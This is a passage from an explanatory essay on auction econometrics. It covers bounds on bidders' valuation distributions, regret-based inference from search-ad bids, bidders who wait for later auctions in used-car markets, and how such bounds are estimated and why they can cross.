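| 3 | $61.87 | $71.05 | $23.68 |
| 4 | $61.64 | $72.03 | $24.01 |
| Equilibrium | $40.00 | $100.00 | $33.33 |

The second round helps most, and rounds after the fourth change very little. Even with unlimited reasoning, the maximum valuation could be anything above about $72. It could be $1,000, for example, if everyone bids a twentieth of her valuation because she expects her rivals to bid even less. The bids therefore give an upper bound on F but no lower bound. Aradillas-López and Tamer doubt that economists would want to drop equilibrium in first-price auctions, since they may then learn so little about valuations.

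Laboratory evidence gives rationalizability some support. Battigalli and Siniscalchi report that participants in first-price experiments usually bid above the equilibrium, and that their deviations are proportionally larger when their valuations are low. Rationalizability's upper limits on bids are also proportionally higher for low valuations. After two rounds of elimination, a bidder with an $80 valuation can bid at most 80 percent of it, while one with a $10 valuation can bid up to 97.5 percent. But participants with moderate or high valuations rarely make very low bids, and rationalizability does not explain why.

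It is also unclear how often bidders' beliefs are badly wrong. Battigalli and Siniscalchi argue that bidders learn slowly because they see their rivals' bids but not the valuations behind them. Allan Collard-Wexler, in a published comment on Aradillas-López and Tamer, replies that a construction firm bidding for a highway contract could look up the bids in similar auctions. This seems right where such records exist, because a bidder needs to know only how her rivals bid and can do without their valuations. The case for rationalizability is stronger when the auction format is new and there are no records to look up.

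### Bidders who are still learning

Advertisers on a search engine may bid for the same search term thousands of times a week. They can try different bids and keep the ones that work, without forming any theory of their rivals. *Econometrics for Learning Agents* (Nekipelov, Syrgkanis and Tardos, 2015) assumes only that advertisers learn well enough to have little regret. A bidder's regret is how much more she would have earned on average if she had always made the single bid that was best in hindsight, with her rivals' bids unchanged. Many simple learning algorithms guarantee that regret shrinks over time, and the analyst doesn't need to know which one a bidder uses.

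Let v be the advertiser's valuation of a click. For any fixed bid b′, let ΔP(b′) be the change in her average number of clicks if she had always bid b′, and ΔC(b′) the change in her average payment. Switching to b′ would have raised her profit by vΔP(b′) − ΔC(b′). If her regret is at most ε, this gain cannot exceed ε for any b′:

vΔP(b′) ≤ ΔC(b′) + ε.

A fixed bid b′ that would have brought more clicks gives an upper limit on v, and one that would have brought fewer gives a lower limit. Each limit equals [ΔC(b′) + ε]/ΔP(b′). The analyst keeps the lowest upper limit and the highest lower limit.

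Suppose an advertiser varied her bids over 1,000 searches and got 100 clicks for $200. Always bidding $3 would have brought 150 clicks for $400, and always bidding $2 would have brought 60 clicks for $100. If she has no regret, the 50 extra clicks from bidding $3 were worth at most $200 to her, so she values a click at $4 or less. The 40 clicks she would have lost by bidding $2 were worth at least the $100 she would have saved, so she values a click at $2.50 or more. If the analyst allows $20 of regret over the 1,000 searches, the range widens to between $2.00 and $4.40.

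Some bids fit no valuation unless the analyst allows for regret. Suppose another advertiser also got 100 clicks for $200, but could have had 90 clicks for $120 by always bidding $2, or 150 clicks for $350 by always bidding $3. With no regret, her valuation would have to be at least $8 and at most $3. The smallest regret that makes these bounds consistent is $41.67, and at that regret the only possible valuation is $3.83.

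The bounds therefore apply to the valuation and the regret together. Nekipelov and colleagues show that the valuation-regret pairs that fit the data form a convex set, which the analyst can calculate by rerunning past auctions with different bids. The calculation requires the rivals' bids and the search engine's rules for ranking ads, both of which the platform has. It also assumes that the advertiser's valuation stays the same throughout. Dropping the equilibrium assumption reduces statistical precision only slightly, since the estimated set approaches the true one almost as fast as equilibrium estimates approach the true values.

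### What Bing advertisers' bids showed

Nekipelov and colleagues studied one week of bids from nine advertising accounts on Bing. The advertisers were all in the same industry and changed their bids often, sometimes several times an hour, which suggests they used software. Each account had many listings, each of which paired an ad with a search term.

For each listing, Nekipelov and colleagues chose the valuation that minimized regret as a share of the profit from the best fixed bid. About 30 percent of listings had almost no regret or negative regret. Regret can be negative because an advertiser who adjusts her bids can do better than any fixed bid. Regret in the other 70 percent was spread roughly evenly between 0 and 40 percent. On average, advertisers bid about 60 percent of their estimated valuations, and those with more regret bid a slightly smaller share.

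Nekipelov and colleagues interpret high-regret listings as ones where the advertiser was still learning. That is plausible, but the listings would look the same if the advertiser's valuation changed during the week or if the advertiser had a goal other than profit. Noti and Syrgkanis (2020), in *Bid Prediction in Repeated Auctions with Learning*, predicted bids on Bing more accurately when they allowed for advertisers who also cared about visibility.

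The 60 percent figure depends on how Nekipelov and colleagues chose a single valuation from each set. *An Experimental Evaluation of Regret-Based Econometrics* (2016) uses a similar rule, picking the valuation with the least regret and taking the middle of the range if several tie. The rule is reasonable when the smallest regret is close to zero. If an advertiser earned only 60 percent of what a fixed bid would have earned, there is less reason to think that her true valuation is the one with the least regret.

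### Bidders who are close to equilibrium

Peysakhovich, Kroer and Lerer (2019), in *Robust Multi-agent Counterfactual Prediction*, apply a limit on regret to both the old auction and the new one. For every recorded bid b<sub>j</sub>, the analyst chooses a valuation v<sub>j</sub> and a bid a<sub>j</sub> in the new auction. The lowest revenue R that she can predict is

min R(a<sub>1</sub>, …, a<sub>m</sub>) subject to Regret<sub>old</sub>(b<sub>j</sub>, v<sub>j</sub>) ≤ ε and Regret<sub>new</sub>(a<sub>j</sub>, v<sub>j</sub>) ≤ ε for every j.

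Regret here is the expected profit a bidder gives up by not making her best bid against the other bids in the same auction format. Replacing the minimum with a maximum gives the highest revenue. The tolerance ε allows for small mistakes by bidders and small errors in the analyst's account of their payoffs. If ε is zero and the usual assumptions hold, the two answers are the same.

The range widens quickly as ε grows. In the first-price auctions with bids spread evenly between $0 and $50, a bidder with valuation v who bids b wins with probability b/50. Her best bid is v/2, and bidding b instead lowers her expected profit by (v − 2b)²/200. With ε = $1, her valuation can therefore differ from 2b by up to $14.14. A bidder who bid $40 could value the object at anywhere from $65.86 to $94.14, instead of exactly $80.

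The same thing happens again in the new auction. If it is a second-price auction, a bidder who bids $14.14 below her valuation also gives up only about $1. In the worst case, the analyst has overestimated every valuation and every bidder then underbids:

| Tolerance (ε) | Share of a bidder's average profit | Possible error in each valuation | Possible error in average revenue, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|
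| $0.01 | 0.06% | $1.41 | $2.83 |
| $0.10 | 0.6% | $4.47 | $8.94 |
| $1.00 | 6% | $14.14 | $28.28 |

For comparison, predicted revenue is $33.33. The last row somewhat overstates how far revenue could fall, because bids cannot go below zero. The range is wide because a bidder's loss depends on the square of her mistake, while revenue changes one for one with a mistake that everyone makes. The analyst therefore has to make the tolerance 100 times smaller to make the range 10 times narrower.

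Peysakhovich and colleagues found the same pattern when they used 1,000 simulated equilibrium bids to predict revenue from second-price auctions with various reserves and from first-price auctions with more bidders. Even with small tolerances, the ranges were much wider than the sampling error, so collecting more bids would have helped little. Another simulation used data from second-price auctions with a reserve equivalent to $50. Those bids contain almost no information about valuations below $50, so the predictions were much less certain for lower reserves than for higher ones.

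The true ranges may be even wider. Finding the exact minimum is computationally hard even with two recorded bids, so Peysakhovich and colleagues search for it step by step. If the search converges, changing any single bid cannot make the prediction worse, but changing several at once might. The results also depended heavily on the highest valuation they allowed.

A tolerance of 6 percent might be too strict for some markets. If regret on Bing was distributed as Nekipelov and colleagues describe, roughly 60 percent of the listings had regret above that level.

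### Bidding under new rules

Even an analyst who knows every valuation has to predict how people will bid when the rules change. Victor Aguirregabiria raised this problem in another comment on Aradillas-López and Tamer. He pointed out that without equilibrium, the model allows many kinds of behavior under the new rules, even if past data identify everything else exactly.

The methods fill this gap differently. The table compares them for a bidder who bid $40 in the first-price auctions above. The rationalizability row applies when valuations are spread evenly between $0 and $100.

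| Assumption about past bids | Valuation behind a $40 bid | Rule for the new auction |
|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium | $80 | Equilibrium |
| Rationalizability | About $45.50 to $100 | Rationalizability |
| Regret of at most $0.10 | $75.53 to $84.47 | None |
| Within $0.10 of equilibrium | $75.53 to $84.47 | Within $0.10 of equilibrium |

How tightly rationalizability bounds revenue depends on the new auction format. In a second-price auction with private values, cautious bidders still bid their valuations, so the analyst can calculate revenue from the valuation distribution F. In a first-price auction without a reserve, revenue could be close to zero. A reserve raises this lower bound because every bidder willing to pay the reserve bids at least that amount. For example, if two bidders have independent valuations spread evenly between $0 and $100, a $50 reserve guarantees average revenue of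 at least $37.50, compared with $41.67 in equilibrium with the same reserve.

Sellers can sometimes choose a format on this basis. With many bidders, the second-highest valuation is usually close to the highest possible one, so a second-price auction earns nearly as much as any first-price auction could. Battigalli and Siniscalchi conclude in their working paper *Rationalizable Bidding in General First-Price Auctions* (2000) that a seller with many bidders should expect more revenue from the second-price auction unless she is extremely optimistic.

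An analyst who wants a single prediction can add a rule for choosing beliefs. Aradillas-López and Tamer suggest one for market-entry games in their reply to Aguirregabiria. It sets each player's belief to a weighted average of the most pessimistic and most optimistic beliefs the model allows, with weights that can depend on observed characteristics. But such a rule brings back the kind of assumption they set out to avoid.

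Low regret in past auctions does not by itself restrict what happens in future ones. The analyst could assume that bidders will also have low regret under the new rules, but this can be a very weak restriction. In a second-price auction, it does not even rule out the equilibrium from the previous section in which the winner pays nothing.

The alternative is to specify how bidders learn. Noti and Syrgkanis estimate an advertiser's payoffs and her learning rule together. In their Bing data, this approach predicted bids better than methods that assume advertisers always respond optimally to the competition. *Response Prediction for Low-Regret Agents* (2019) studies the same kind of prediction problem more generally, with bids as one application. However, a learning rule that fits bids under one auction format may fit less well under another.

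*Advancing Ad Auction Realism* (2023) instead simulates auctions between bidders that use a standard learning algorithm called Hedge, which gradually shifts toward bids that would have earned more in the past. This method works for any auction format and is especially natural if advertisers bid through software. But it is much less robust than Nekipelov and colleagues' approach, which did not require the analyst to know the algorithm. Advertisers might also switch software when the auction rules change. Zhang's 2026 revenue guarantee for bidding algorithms does not require choosing a particular algorithm, but it covers the worst case rather than predicting what will happen.

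Peysakhovich and colleagues' method includes a rule for the new auction, as does the Bayes correlated equilibrium approach, which requires full equilibrium but allows for any information. Peysakhovich and colleagues use the same tolerance for both auctions, but a larger tolerance for the new one would often make sense because bidders probably make larger mistakes in an unfamiliar format, at least at first. Haile and Tamer's use of revenue equivalence is stricter about the new auction than the old one. This is easier to defend when predicting revenue after bidders have had time to adjust than when predicting revenue from the first few sales.

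## What if a bidder would rather wait for the next auction?

Under Assumption 2, no bidder lets a rival win at a price she would be willing to beat. But a bidder who expects a similar object to come up next week might do that. Haile and Tamer ruled this out by assuming that each timber auction was independent of all the others. Kim and colleagues replaced Assumption 2 with a weaker version that allows for waiting, and applied it to two markets for used cars.

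### When bidders let a rival win

Assumption 2 might also fail if bidding is costly. Suppose Ben values an item at $80 in an online auction, and each bid costs him $2 worth of time and effort. Ann opens with a jump to $60, which suggests to Ben that he has only a one-in-ten chance of winning with a bid of $65. His expected gain from that bid is $1.50, less than the $2 it would cost him, so he gives up. An analyst who relies on Assumption 2 concludes that he values the item at $65 or less.

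Haile and Tamer cite models by Christopher Avery and by Kent Daniel and David Hirshleifer in which bidders behave like this. They doubt that bidding costs matter much when everyone is in the same room, as at the timber sales, but think they could matter in internet auctions that last several days.

Some internet auctions also close at a fixed time. If Ann bids $65 with two seconds left, Ben may be willing to pay $70 but have no time to bid. Auctioneers who call "going once, going twice" avoid this problem because they give every bidder a chance to respond.

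The option to wait is harder to avoid because it comes from the market, not from the rules of one auction. Backus and Lewis observe that buyers in many auction markets get repeated chances to buy. The timber sales may be an example. Haile and Tamer found that valuations were lower when the Forest Service had recently sold more timber in the region. A one-standard-deviation increase in those sales lowered the median valuation by about $10 per thousand board feet. If past sales matter to sawmills, sales they expect soon probably matter too.

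In all of these cases, the winning bid can be well below the second-highest valuation, which makes the lower bound on F too high. The upper bound is still correct because it depends only on Assumption 1. But the seller can no longer rely on the worst-case revenue she calculates from it, because that calculation also assumes the price will reach the second-highest valuation, and bidders who can wait may stop bidding before it does.

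### A precise but wrong answer

Suppose a seller auctions two items, one after the other, to three bidders who each want only one. Each bidder's valuation of the first item is drawn independently and uniformly between $0 and $100, and each values the second item half as much as the first. There is no minimum increment, and bidders cannot see when their rivals drop out.

In the second auction, nobody has a reason to wait, so the two remaining bidders stay in up to their valuations. In the first auction, a bidder who values the item at $80 has to decide when to stop. Her exact stopping point matters only if her strongest rival is about to stop at the same price, which in equilibrium means he also values the item at about $80. If she lets him win, she will face only the weakest bidder in the second auction and get an item worth $40 to her for $20 on average. Waiting is therefore worth $20 to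 her, so she stops at $60 in the first auction.

The same reasoning applies at every valuation, so all bidders stop at three quarters of their valuations. The top two bids are equal, as they would be in the button auction model. Haile and Tamer's bounds collapse to a single distribution, in which 67 percent of valuations are at or below $50, while the true share is 50 percent. Because the bounds do not cross, the analyst cannot detect the mistake from the first-auction bids.

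The estimate still correctly describes the most that bidders will pay now, given that they can wait. That might be enough for an analyst who wants to predict the effect of a small change to the first auction. It is only a rough guide, however, because even a reserve price in the first auction could change who is left to compete in the second. If the seller plans to cancel the second auction or change its rules, the analyst needs to know the valuations themselves.

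### Limiting the value of waiting

Kim and colleagues keep Assumption 1 and assume that a losing bidder expects to gain at least as much from waiting as she would have from beating the winning bid. They do not assume that bidders are in equilibrium.

They write a bidder's valuation of an object as θq, where q is the object's quality, which is the same for everyone, and θ is the bidder's own taste for objects of this kind. They call q the common value component, but every bidder knows q and so has nothing to learn about it from the others. F is now the distribution of θ.

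Let q<sub>1</sub> be the quality of the current object, q<sub>2</sub> the quality of the next one, and b the current winning bid. A loser could have won by paying b + Δ, for a profit of θq<sub>1</sub> − (b + Δ). If W is the value of waiting, then

θq<sub>1</sub> − (b + Δ) ≤ W.

The analyst does not know W, because it depends on what the bidder expects her rivals to do. But if only one more auction follows, the best thing that could happen to her is to win the next object and pay nothing, so W is at most θq<sub>2</sub>. Substituting this and rearranging gives

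θ ≤ (b + Δ)/(q<sub>1</sub> − q<sub>2</sub>), if q<sub>1</sub> > q<sub>2</sub>.

For example, suppose an item sells for $70 and the minimum increment is $5. The limit on what a loser would have paid for it depends on how good the next item is:

| Value of the next item, relative to the current one | Highest possible valuation of the current item among losers |
|---|---|
| Nothing | $75 |
| 25% | $100 |
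| 50% | $150 |
| 90% | $750 |
| 100% or more | No limit |

If there is no next item, the limit is the same as under the original Assumption 2. If the next item is nearly as good as the current one, losing the auction reveals almost nothing about a bidder's valuation.

These limits are loose because they allow for a bidder who expects to get the next item for free, which she cannot expect if the next auction has an opening price. Suppose the next item is worth 25 percent as much to her as the current one, and bidding on it opens at $10, so she would have to pay at least $15 including the increment. If she values the current item at $80, she could earn $5 by winning it for $75. The next item is worth $20 to her, so she could earn at most $5 by waiting. With a higher valuation, she would earn more by winning now than by waiting, so the limit falls from $100 to $80.

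This limit replaces the winning bid plus Δ in the lower bound on F, and the rest of the method is the same as Haile and Tamer's. In the example with three bidders, the limit is twice the winning bid, and the analyst finds that between 33 and 67 percent of valuations are at or below $50. This range is wide, but it contains the true share of 50 percent.

The limit also holds if bidders are impatient, if the next auction might not take place, or if they are too optimistic about their chances of winning it, because in each case they still expect to gain at most θq<sub>2</sub> by waiting.

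Kim and colleagues say that the limit holds even when bidders have only noisy information about future objects. This is true if q<sub>2</sub> is the quality that bidders expected. If they expected a good car and a bad one turned up, an analyst who uses the bad car's quality will underestimate the value of waiting and set the limit too low.

### The order of the objects

When several auctions remain, a bidder may be waiting for an item other than the next one. Suppose the first item sells for $70, the second is worth 25 percent as much to bidders as the first, and the third is worth 90 percent as much as the first. A bidder who values the first item at $200 might lose it because she is waiting for the third, which is worth $180 to her. An analyst who considers only the second item would wrongly conclude that no loser values the first at more than $100.

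Kim and colleagues therefore add the condition that each remaining object is worth less than the one before it. Waiting can then never be worth more than getting the next object for free. The condition only has to hold from the current auction onward, so the analyst can use the end of a sequence even if the earlier part is out of order. If the remaining objects are not in descending order, she can instead compare the current object with the best one still to come. The resulting limit, $750 in the example, is correct but almost useless.

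The condition determines which auctions the analyst can use, and she may have to discard most of them. It does not require sellers to put their best objects first. She does not need the condition in the last auction of a sequence, because bidders have nothing left to wait for and the original Assumption 2 applies.

Another complication is that winners leave if each bidder wants only one object. The strongest bidders tend to buy early, so those who remain are not typical draws from F. An analyst who ignores this will underestimate valuations in later auctions. Kim and colleagues give a correction for a fixed group of bidders. After one sale, for instance, the second-highest remaining valuation is at least the third highest in the original group. The correction weakens the bounds more with each sale.

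### Simulated sequences

Kim and colleagues tested the bounds on simulated pairs of auctions with ten bidders, running each experiment 500 times with 500 pairs. The second item was worth 1 to 20 percent as much as the first in one experiment and 70 to 90 percent as much in another. A final experiment kept the 70 to 90 percent range but gave the second auction a 50 percent chance of taking place.

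Haile and Tamer's lower bound exceeded the upper bound over a substantial part of the range in all three experiments. The crossing must come from comparing the two auctions, because a lower bound from winning bids cannot exceed an upper bound from the second-highest bids in the same auctions. Bidders in the second auction cannot wait, so they bid closer to their valuations, and their bids reveal the error in the first. An analyst with records of only the first auction would probably have missed the error, as in the example with three bidders.

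In the experiment where the second item was worth much less than the first, the new bounds contained the true distribution over most of its range. In the other two, the bounds were so narrow that chance errors made them cross at isolated points. All three experiments used substantial opening prices in the second auction, which help narrow the bounds, so sales without opening prices would be a harder test.

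### Used cars in Korea

The first application uses records from a wholesale auction house in Suwon, South Korea, from October 2001 to December 2002. On a typical day, the house offered 733 cars, one at a time, to 150 to 200 dealers. The price rose by 30,000 won (about $20) every three seconds, and dealers pressed a button to show that they were still interested. Unlike in the button auction model, a dealer who dropped out could return.

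The dealers had a catalog of the day's cars a few days in advance, so they knew which cars they could wait for. Of 100,858 auction records, 53,241 ended in a sale, and 48,753 of those include the top two bids. Kim and colleagues analyzed 43,165 of them in five categories of car. They estimated each car's quality from characteristics such as its age, engine size and condition.

Their main estimates assume that the dealer's only alternative is the next car in the same category. This leaves 15,817 pairs in which the next car was worth less. The table compares the resulting bounds on F with bounds whose lower limit uses only the last auction of the day in each category. The width is the average gap between the upper and lower bounds.

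| Category | Pairs of cars | Average width, using the next car | Average width, using only last auctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic sedans, gasoline | 5,070 | 0.067 | 0.067 |
| Manual sedans, gasoline | 3,812 | 0.065 | 0.065 |
| Manual non-sedans, gasoline | 2,942 | 0.106 | 0.129 |
| Automatic non-sedans, gasoline | 2,076 | 0.107 | 0.110 |
| Manual non-sedans, diesel | 1,917 | 0.029 | 0.029 |

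The bounds are narrow, but the new inequality does little to narrow them. In three of the five categories, the average width is the same without it. Kim and colleagues also compared each car with the best one still to come that day. This left only 2,370 pairs, and the average widths were no smaller than with the last auctions alone.

The results therefore depend mostly on the last auctions of the day, when dealers supposedly had no reason to wait. That assumption is questionable because the auction house held weekly sales and the same dealers kept coming back. A dealer who missed the last sedan of the day could try again at the next sale. If dealers took this into account, the lower bound on F is too high even in the last auctions.

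Dealers also often bought several cars in a day, but the model assumes each bidder wants one. Kim and colleagues treat each purchase as a separate need, so a dealer who has just bought a car returns as a new bidder. This assumption also lets them treat the bidders in the last auction as typical draws from F. But if dealers with urgent needs bought early and then stopped, those left at the end of the day would have lower valuations than average, and the lower bound would again be too high.

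The number of bidders is also uncertain. The records don't list who was interested in each car, so Kim and colleagues count the dealers who bought at least one car in the same category that day. The median count ranges from 28 to 57 across the categories. A wrong count would move both bounds in the same direction, so the narrow gap between them doesn't reflect this source of error.

### Enthusiast cars online

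The second application is to Cars and Bids, a US website that auctions cars to enthusiasts. Each auction lasts seven days, and new ones open all the time, so there is never a last auction in which it would be safe to make the original Assumption 2. The lower bound on F therefore has to come entirely from the new inequality.

Kim and colleagues use 10,811 auctions from January 2024 to July 2025. The median auction had about 14 bidders and a winning bid of $18,750. For each bidder, they list the auctions she entered in the same metropolitan area and month, and treat the next auction on her list as her alternative to winning the current one. Of 8,489 consecutive pairs, they keep the 4,137 in which the next car was worth less. The average width of the bounds ranges from 0.12 to 0.18 across five groups of similar vehicles, or from 0.15 to 0.21 after allowing for sampling error.

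These bounds are wider than the Korean ones and less reliable. A bidder on the website can see the current listings but not the cars that will appear later. She may let a car go because she hopes for a better one, then settle for a worse one when nothing better arrives. Keeping only the pairs in which the next car was worse over-represents these disappointments. The analyst then underestimates what the bidder expected to gain by waiting, and the lower bound on F may be too high.

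The method also assumes that a bidder's taste is the same for every car in a group. Someone who would pay 20 percent more than a typical bidder for one car must be willing to pay 20 percent more for the next. Enthusiasts may not fit this assumption, since many are looking for a particular model. Kim and colleagues also found signs that many of the 14 bidders were not seriously competing, which would be another reason to distrust the lower bound.

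### How much does waiting cost the seller?

To estimate how the option to wait affects prices, Kim and colleagues need to know what waiting is actually worth to bidders. An upper limit is not enough, so they bring in a formula for equilibrium prices in a pair of auctions. If the second auction takes place with probability τ, the option to wait lowers the average price in the first by

τq<sub>2</sub>(E[θ<sub>n−1:n</sub>] − E[θ<sub>n−2:n</sub>]).

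The bidder with the second-highest valuation sets the price in the first auction. If she waits, she wins the second item at the third-highest bidder's valuation, and her profit is the difference between her own valuation of that item and the price. In the earlier example with three bidders, the second-highest valuation of the first item averages $50 and the third-highest $25. The second item is worth half as much, so if the second auction is certain to take place, her profit from waiting averages $12.50. The option to wait therefore lowers the average price of the first item from $50 to $37.50.

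The table gives the results for the Korean auctions, in millions of won:

| Category | First-auction revenue, no second auction | First-auction revenue, certain second auction | Reduction due to waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic sedans, gasoline | 5.09–6.07 | 4.55–5.46 | 0.20–0.94 |
| Manual sedans, gasoline | 2.58–3.05 | 2.30–2.77 | 0.08–0.48 |
| Manual non-sedans, gasoline | 3.13–3.70 | 2.81–3.40 | 0.04–0.58 |
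| Automatic non-sedans, gasoline | 4.28–4.79 | 3.91–4.40 | 0.15–0.61 |
| Manual non-sedans, diesel | 6.80–7.18 | 6.07–6.49 | 0.56–0.86 |

Kim and colleagues conclude that waiting lowers first-auction revenue by 8 to 11 percent. These figures are the declines at the two ends of the revenue range. They don't bound the effect of waiting, because the true distribution could lie between the two bounds and imply a larger or smaller reduction.

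The last column does bound the effect, but much less precisely. For manual non-sedans with gasoline engines, the reduction could be from about 1 to 19 percent of revenue. These ranges are wider than necessary because they combine the second-highest valuation under one distribution with the third-highest under another. Using the same F for both would give a narrower range within this one.

The estimates also require more assumptions than the bounds on F do. The price formula comes from an equilibrium model, although Kim and colleagues write that their counterfactuals need no additional equilibrium assumptions. The model has two auctions, but the Suwon auction house sold hundreds of cars a day, so dealers who lost one auction usually had many more chances to buy.

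The seller is better off holding the second auction, even if bidders' option to wait lowers the price of the first car. The second auction raises both the lower and upper bounds on total revenue by 13 to 30 percent, depending on the category.

### More bidders and higher reserves

Kim and colleagues estimate that a typical Cars and Bids auction has about eight serious bidders, and they ask what would happen if the website attracted more. Raising the number to 20 increases the lower end of the revenue range by 40 to 46 percent and the upper end by 36 to 65 percent, depending on the group of vehicles. They assume the new bidders' valuations come from the same distribution as those of the existing serious bidders.

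An investment that costs less than the increase in the lower end may still be unprofitable under some distributions consistent with the data, contrary to what Kim and colleagues suggest. The distribution with the lowest revenue is not the one with the smallest gain from extra bidders. Extra bidders add little when valuations are close together, and a distribution between the bounds can be less spread out than the upper bound.

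The calculation also assumes that the price equals the second-highest valuation, as it would if nobody could wait. But bidders in this market can always wait for another car, which was the reason for using the new bounds. More competition would also raise prices in future auctions, making waiting less attractive. The total effect on revenue could therefore be quite different from these estimates.

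Kim and colleagues also calculate maximin reserve prices for the website, but the revenue formula they print is wrong because it omits the reserve multiplied by the probability that at least two bidders are willing to pay it. In the seller's first example, the formula puts revenue from the $50 reserve at $29.17 instead of $41.67, which makes the reserve look worse than having none.

The working paper by Kim and colleagues is dated May 14, 2026, and its publisher, the research center cemmap, lists no later version. Sellers should not rely on these reserve prices until Kim and colleagues correct the formula and repeat the calculation.

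A corrected formula would still describe only a single auction. If the website raised reserves on all of its cars, bidders would have less to gain by waiting and might bid more for the current car. Predicting how much more would require a model of what bidders expect from future auctions, and the bounds on F were designed to avoid needing such a model.

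## How are the bounds estimated, and what does it mean when they cross?

Haile and Tamer's formulas require the true distribution of bids, but an analyst has only a sample of auctions. The simplest estimator, called the plug-in estimator, replaces each G<sub>i:n</sub>(v) with the share of n-bidder auctions in the sample whose i-th lowest bid is at or below v. With enough auctions of every size, the estimates approach the true bounds. In smaller samples, the estimated bounds tend to be too narrow, and the lower bound can end up above the upper one even when every assumption is true.

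### Picking the lowest of several estimates

Suppose two different ranks of bids each imply that F(100) is at most 0.30. The analyst's estimate of each limit is equally likely to be 0.26 or 0.34, independently of the other. Each estimate is right on average, but she keeps the lower of the two, which is 0.26 in three samples out of four and averages 0.28. With ten such limits, the lowest would almost always be 0.26.

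The lower bound has the opposite problem, because she keeps the highest of several estimates. Suppose two lower limits each have a true value of 0.28, and each estimate is equally likely to be 0.24 or 0.32. If all the errors are unrelated, her bounds cross in 56 percent of samples. With only one upper and one lower limit, they would cross in 25 percent.

The bias is largest when several limits are close together, because sampling error then determines which estimate is lowest. In the button auction model, every losing bid equals the loser's valuation, so all the losing bids give the same limit. The plug-in estimator is therefore most biased when the bids are most informative about valuations.

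Haile and Tamer replace the minimum with a weighted average that favors the lower estimates. Each estimate y gets a weight proportional to exp(ρy), where ρ is a negative number chosen by the analyst. At ρ = 0 this would be an ordinary average, and it approaches the minimum as ρ becomes more negative. With ρ = −20, estimates of 0.26 and 0.34 get weights of 83 and 17 percent, and the result is 0.273. Haile and Tamer estimate the lower bound the same way, but with a positive ρ. They move ρ further from zero as the sample grows, so the adjustment disappears in large samples. This smoothing made crossings rare in their simulations.

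However, whether the bounds cross depends partly on the analyst's choice of ρ. Haile and Tamer point out that she can prevent crossing altogether by giving ρ the opposite sign and making it very large, which in effect keeps the highest upper limit and the lowest lower limit. The bounds would then not cross even if an assumption were badly wrong.

The weights also ignore how precise each estimate is. *Intersection Bounds* (Chernozhukov, Lee and Rosen, 2009) developed a correction for this. The analyst adds a multiple of the standard error (the typical size of the sampling error) to each estimated upper limit, then chooses the lowest result. Suppose one estimate is 0.28 with a standard error of 0.05, another is 0.30 with a standard error of 0.01, and the multiple is one. The corrected limits are 0.33 and 0.31, so she reports 0.31 instead of 0.28.

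Chernozhukov and colleagues choose the multiple so that, in large samples, the estimated upper bound is at or above the true one at least half of the time, and the estimated lower bound is at or below the true one at least half of the time. Economists call such an estimator half-median unbiased. *Assumption Smuggling in Intermediate Outcome Tests of Causal Mechanisms* (2024), which applies the method outside auctions, notes that no estimator of such bounds can be unbiased in the ordinary sense, and warns against reporting the standard error of whichever limit happened to be lowest, because that ignores the uncertainty about the others.

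### Too few low bids

Low valuations cause a different problem when auctions have many bidders. Suppose 30 percent of valuations are at or below $100 and each auction has ten bidders. The second-highest valuation is at or below $100 in only about one auction in 7,000. An analyst with 500 auctions, each ending at the second-highest valuation, will probably see none that end at or below $100. Her estimate of that probability is then zero, and so is her upper bound on F(100). If she sees one, the upper bound jumps to 0.41.

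Kim and colleagues describe a 2013 result by Konrad Menzel and Paolo Morganti that explains this instability. Near the ends of the distribution, the inverse function φ is so steep that it can magnify small errors in the share of bids without limit. When all of F is estimated from a single rank, the error may shrink only in proportion to T<sup>−1/n</sup>, where T is the number of auctions. With ten bidders, the analyst could need 1,024 times as many auctions to halve the error.

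In this example, the lowest of ten valuations is at or below $100 in 97 percent of auctions, so the lowest bids contain plenty of information about F(100) but little about high valuations. Kim and colleagues therefore tried choosing the ranks separately at each price. Their rule uses a rank only if at least one auction in the sample has a bid of that rank at or below the price and at least five have one close to that price.

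They compared this rule with five alternatives in simulations with 2,000 auctions. The table gives the results for ten bidders. Coverage is the share of points at which the true F was between the estimated bounds, and the left tail is the region where F is below 0.1.

| Method for the upper bound | Coverage | Coverage in the left tail | Upper bound below the true F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second-highest bid only | 65.6% | 1.4% | 30.7% |
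| Minimum over all ranks | 65.0% | 1.4% | 31.2% |
| Minimum with a bias correction | 65.3% | 1.4% | 30.9% |
| Smoothed bid distributions | 30.3% | 1.4% | 66.1% |
| Average weighted by precision | 71.5% | 100% | 27.8% |
| Ranks chosen at each price | 90.5% | 100% | 8.0% |

The bias correction hardly helped because the main problem was that the sample lacked low bids, and no correction can supply them. Kim and colleagues also used a simpler version than the one described above. They resampled the auctions to estimate how far the minimum falls by chance, then raised the bound by that amount. The full method might have done better, although it would face the same shortage.

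Choosing ranks at each price had clearly the best coverage of the six methods. But wider bounds cover the truth more often, and the published comparison does not list widths. The rule's thresholds, such as the five nearby bids, are also a matter of judgment.

### Pooling auctions of different sizes

Small auctions are another source of information about low valuations. Haile and Tamer's method handles each number of bidders separately, which can leave only a few auctions in each group. Kim and colleagues instead combine all the auctions in one equation. Let Ĝ(v) be the share of all auctions in which the second-highest bid is at or below v. The upper bound is the value of F(v) that solves

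Ĝ(v) = average over all auctions of {nF(v)<sup>n−1</sup> − (n − 1)F(v)<sup>n</sup>}.

The expression in braces is the probability that the second-highest of n valuations is at or below v. Suppose half the auctions have three bidders and half have ten, and the second-highest bid is at or below $100 in 25.5 percent of them. If F(100) were one half, the second-highest valuation would be at or below $100 in 50 percent of the small auctions and 1 percent of the large ones, or 25.5 percent overall. This matches the observed share, so the upper bound on F(100) is one half. Almost all the information at this price comes from the small auctions, while the large ones matter more at higher prices.

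Kim and colleagues tested the method on simulated auctions with 2 to 20 bidders. The upper bound was below the true F at only 0.8 percent of points. Assuming that every auction had 11 bidders, the median number, raised this to 1.7 percent, and assuming that every auction had two raised it to 87 percent.

Pooling has two drawbacks. With unlimited data, the pooled upper bound is at least as high as the lowest separate one, because it averages over auction sizes instead of using the most informative size. Pooling also removes a check on the analyst's assumptions. If better objects attract more bidders, the bounds from different auction sizes may contradict one another, but she won't see the conflict in the pooled bounds.

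### Confidence intervals

An estimated range reflects what the analyst could not learn even with unlimited data, but she also needs to allow for sampling error. She can construct a 95 percent confidence interval to contain either the whole identified set or just the true value, wherever it lies in the set, in at least 95 percent of samples.

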